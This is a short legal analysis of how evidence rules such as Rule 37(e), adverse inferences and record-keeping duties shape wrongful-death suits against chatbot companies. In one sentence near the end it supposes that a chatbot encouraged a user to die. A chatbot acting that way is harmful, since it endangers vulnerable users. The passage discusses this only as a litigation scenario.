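A company's lawyers might advise it not to score messages for suicide risk or study its users, since families could use the results against it. Adverse inferences deter a company from destroying records but can make this problem worse, because Rule 37(e) applies only to information that a party has lost, not to scores it never calculated.

A law that required a minimum record would remove much of that advantage, since a missing item would be a violation. It could also make sanctions easier to win. According to *Rule 37(e)*, a judge may infer that a company acted deliberately if it ignored a record-keeping duty it normally follows. If the duty exists to protect people like the plaintiff, the judge may also conclude that the company should have expected the lawsuit.

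Research is harder to compel than record-keeping. American law keeps some of hospitals' internal safety reviews out of malpractice suits so that staff will speak frankly. Legislators could protect a chatbot company's voluntary studies in the same way, while still allowing logs and test results to be used in lawsuits. That might produce more research, but it could keep families from seeing the best evidence of what the company knew.

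An adverse inference also helps less in proving causation than families may hope. If a company deliberately deleted a user's last conversation, jurors could assume that the chatbot had encouraged him to die. They would still have to decide from other evidence whether he would have lived without that encouragement.
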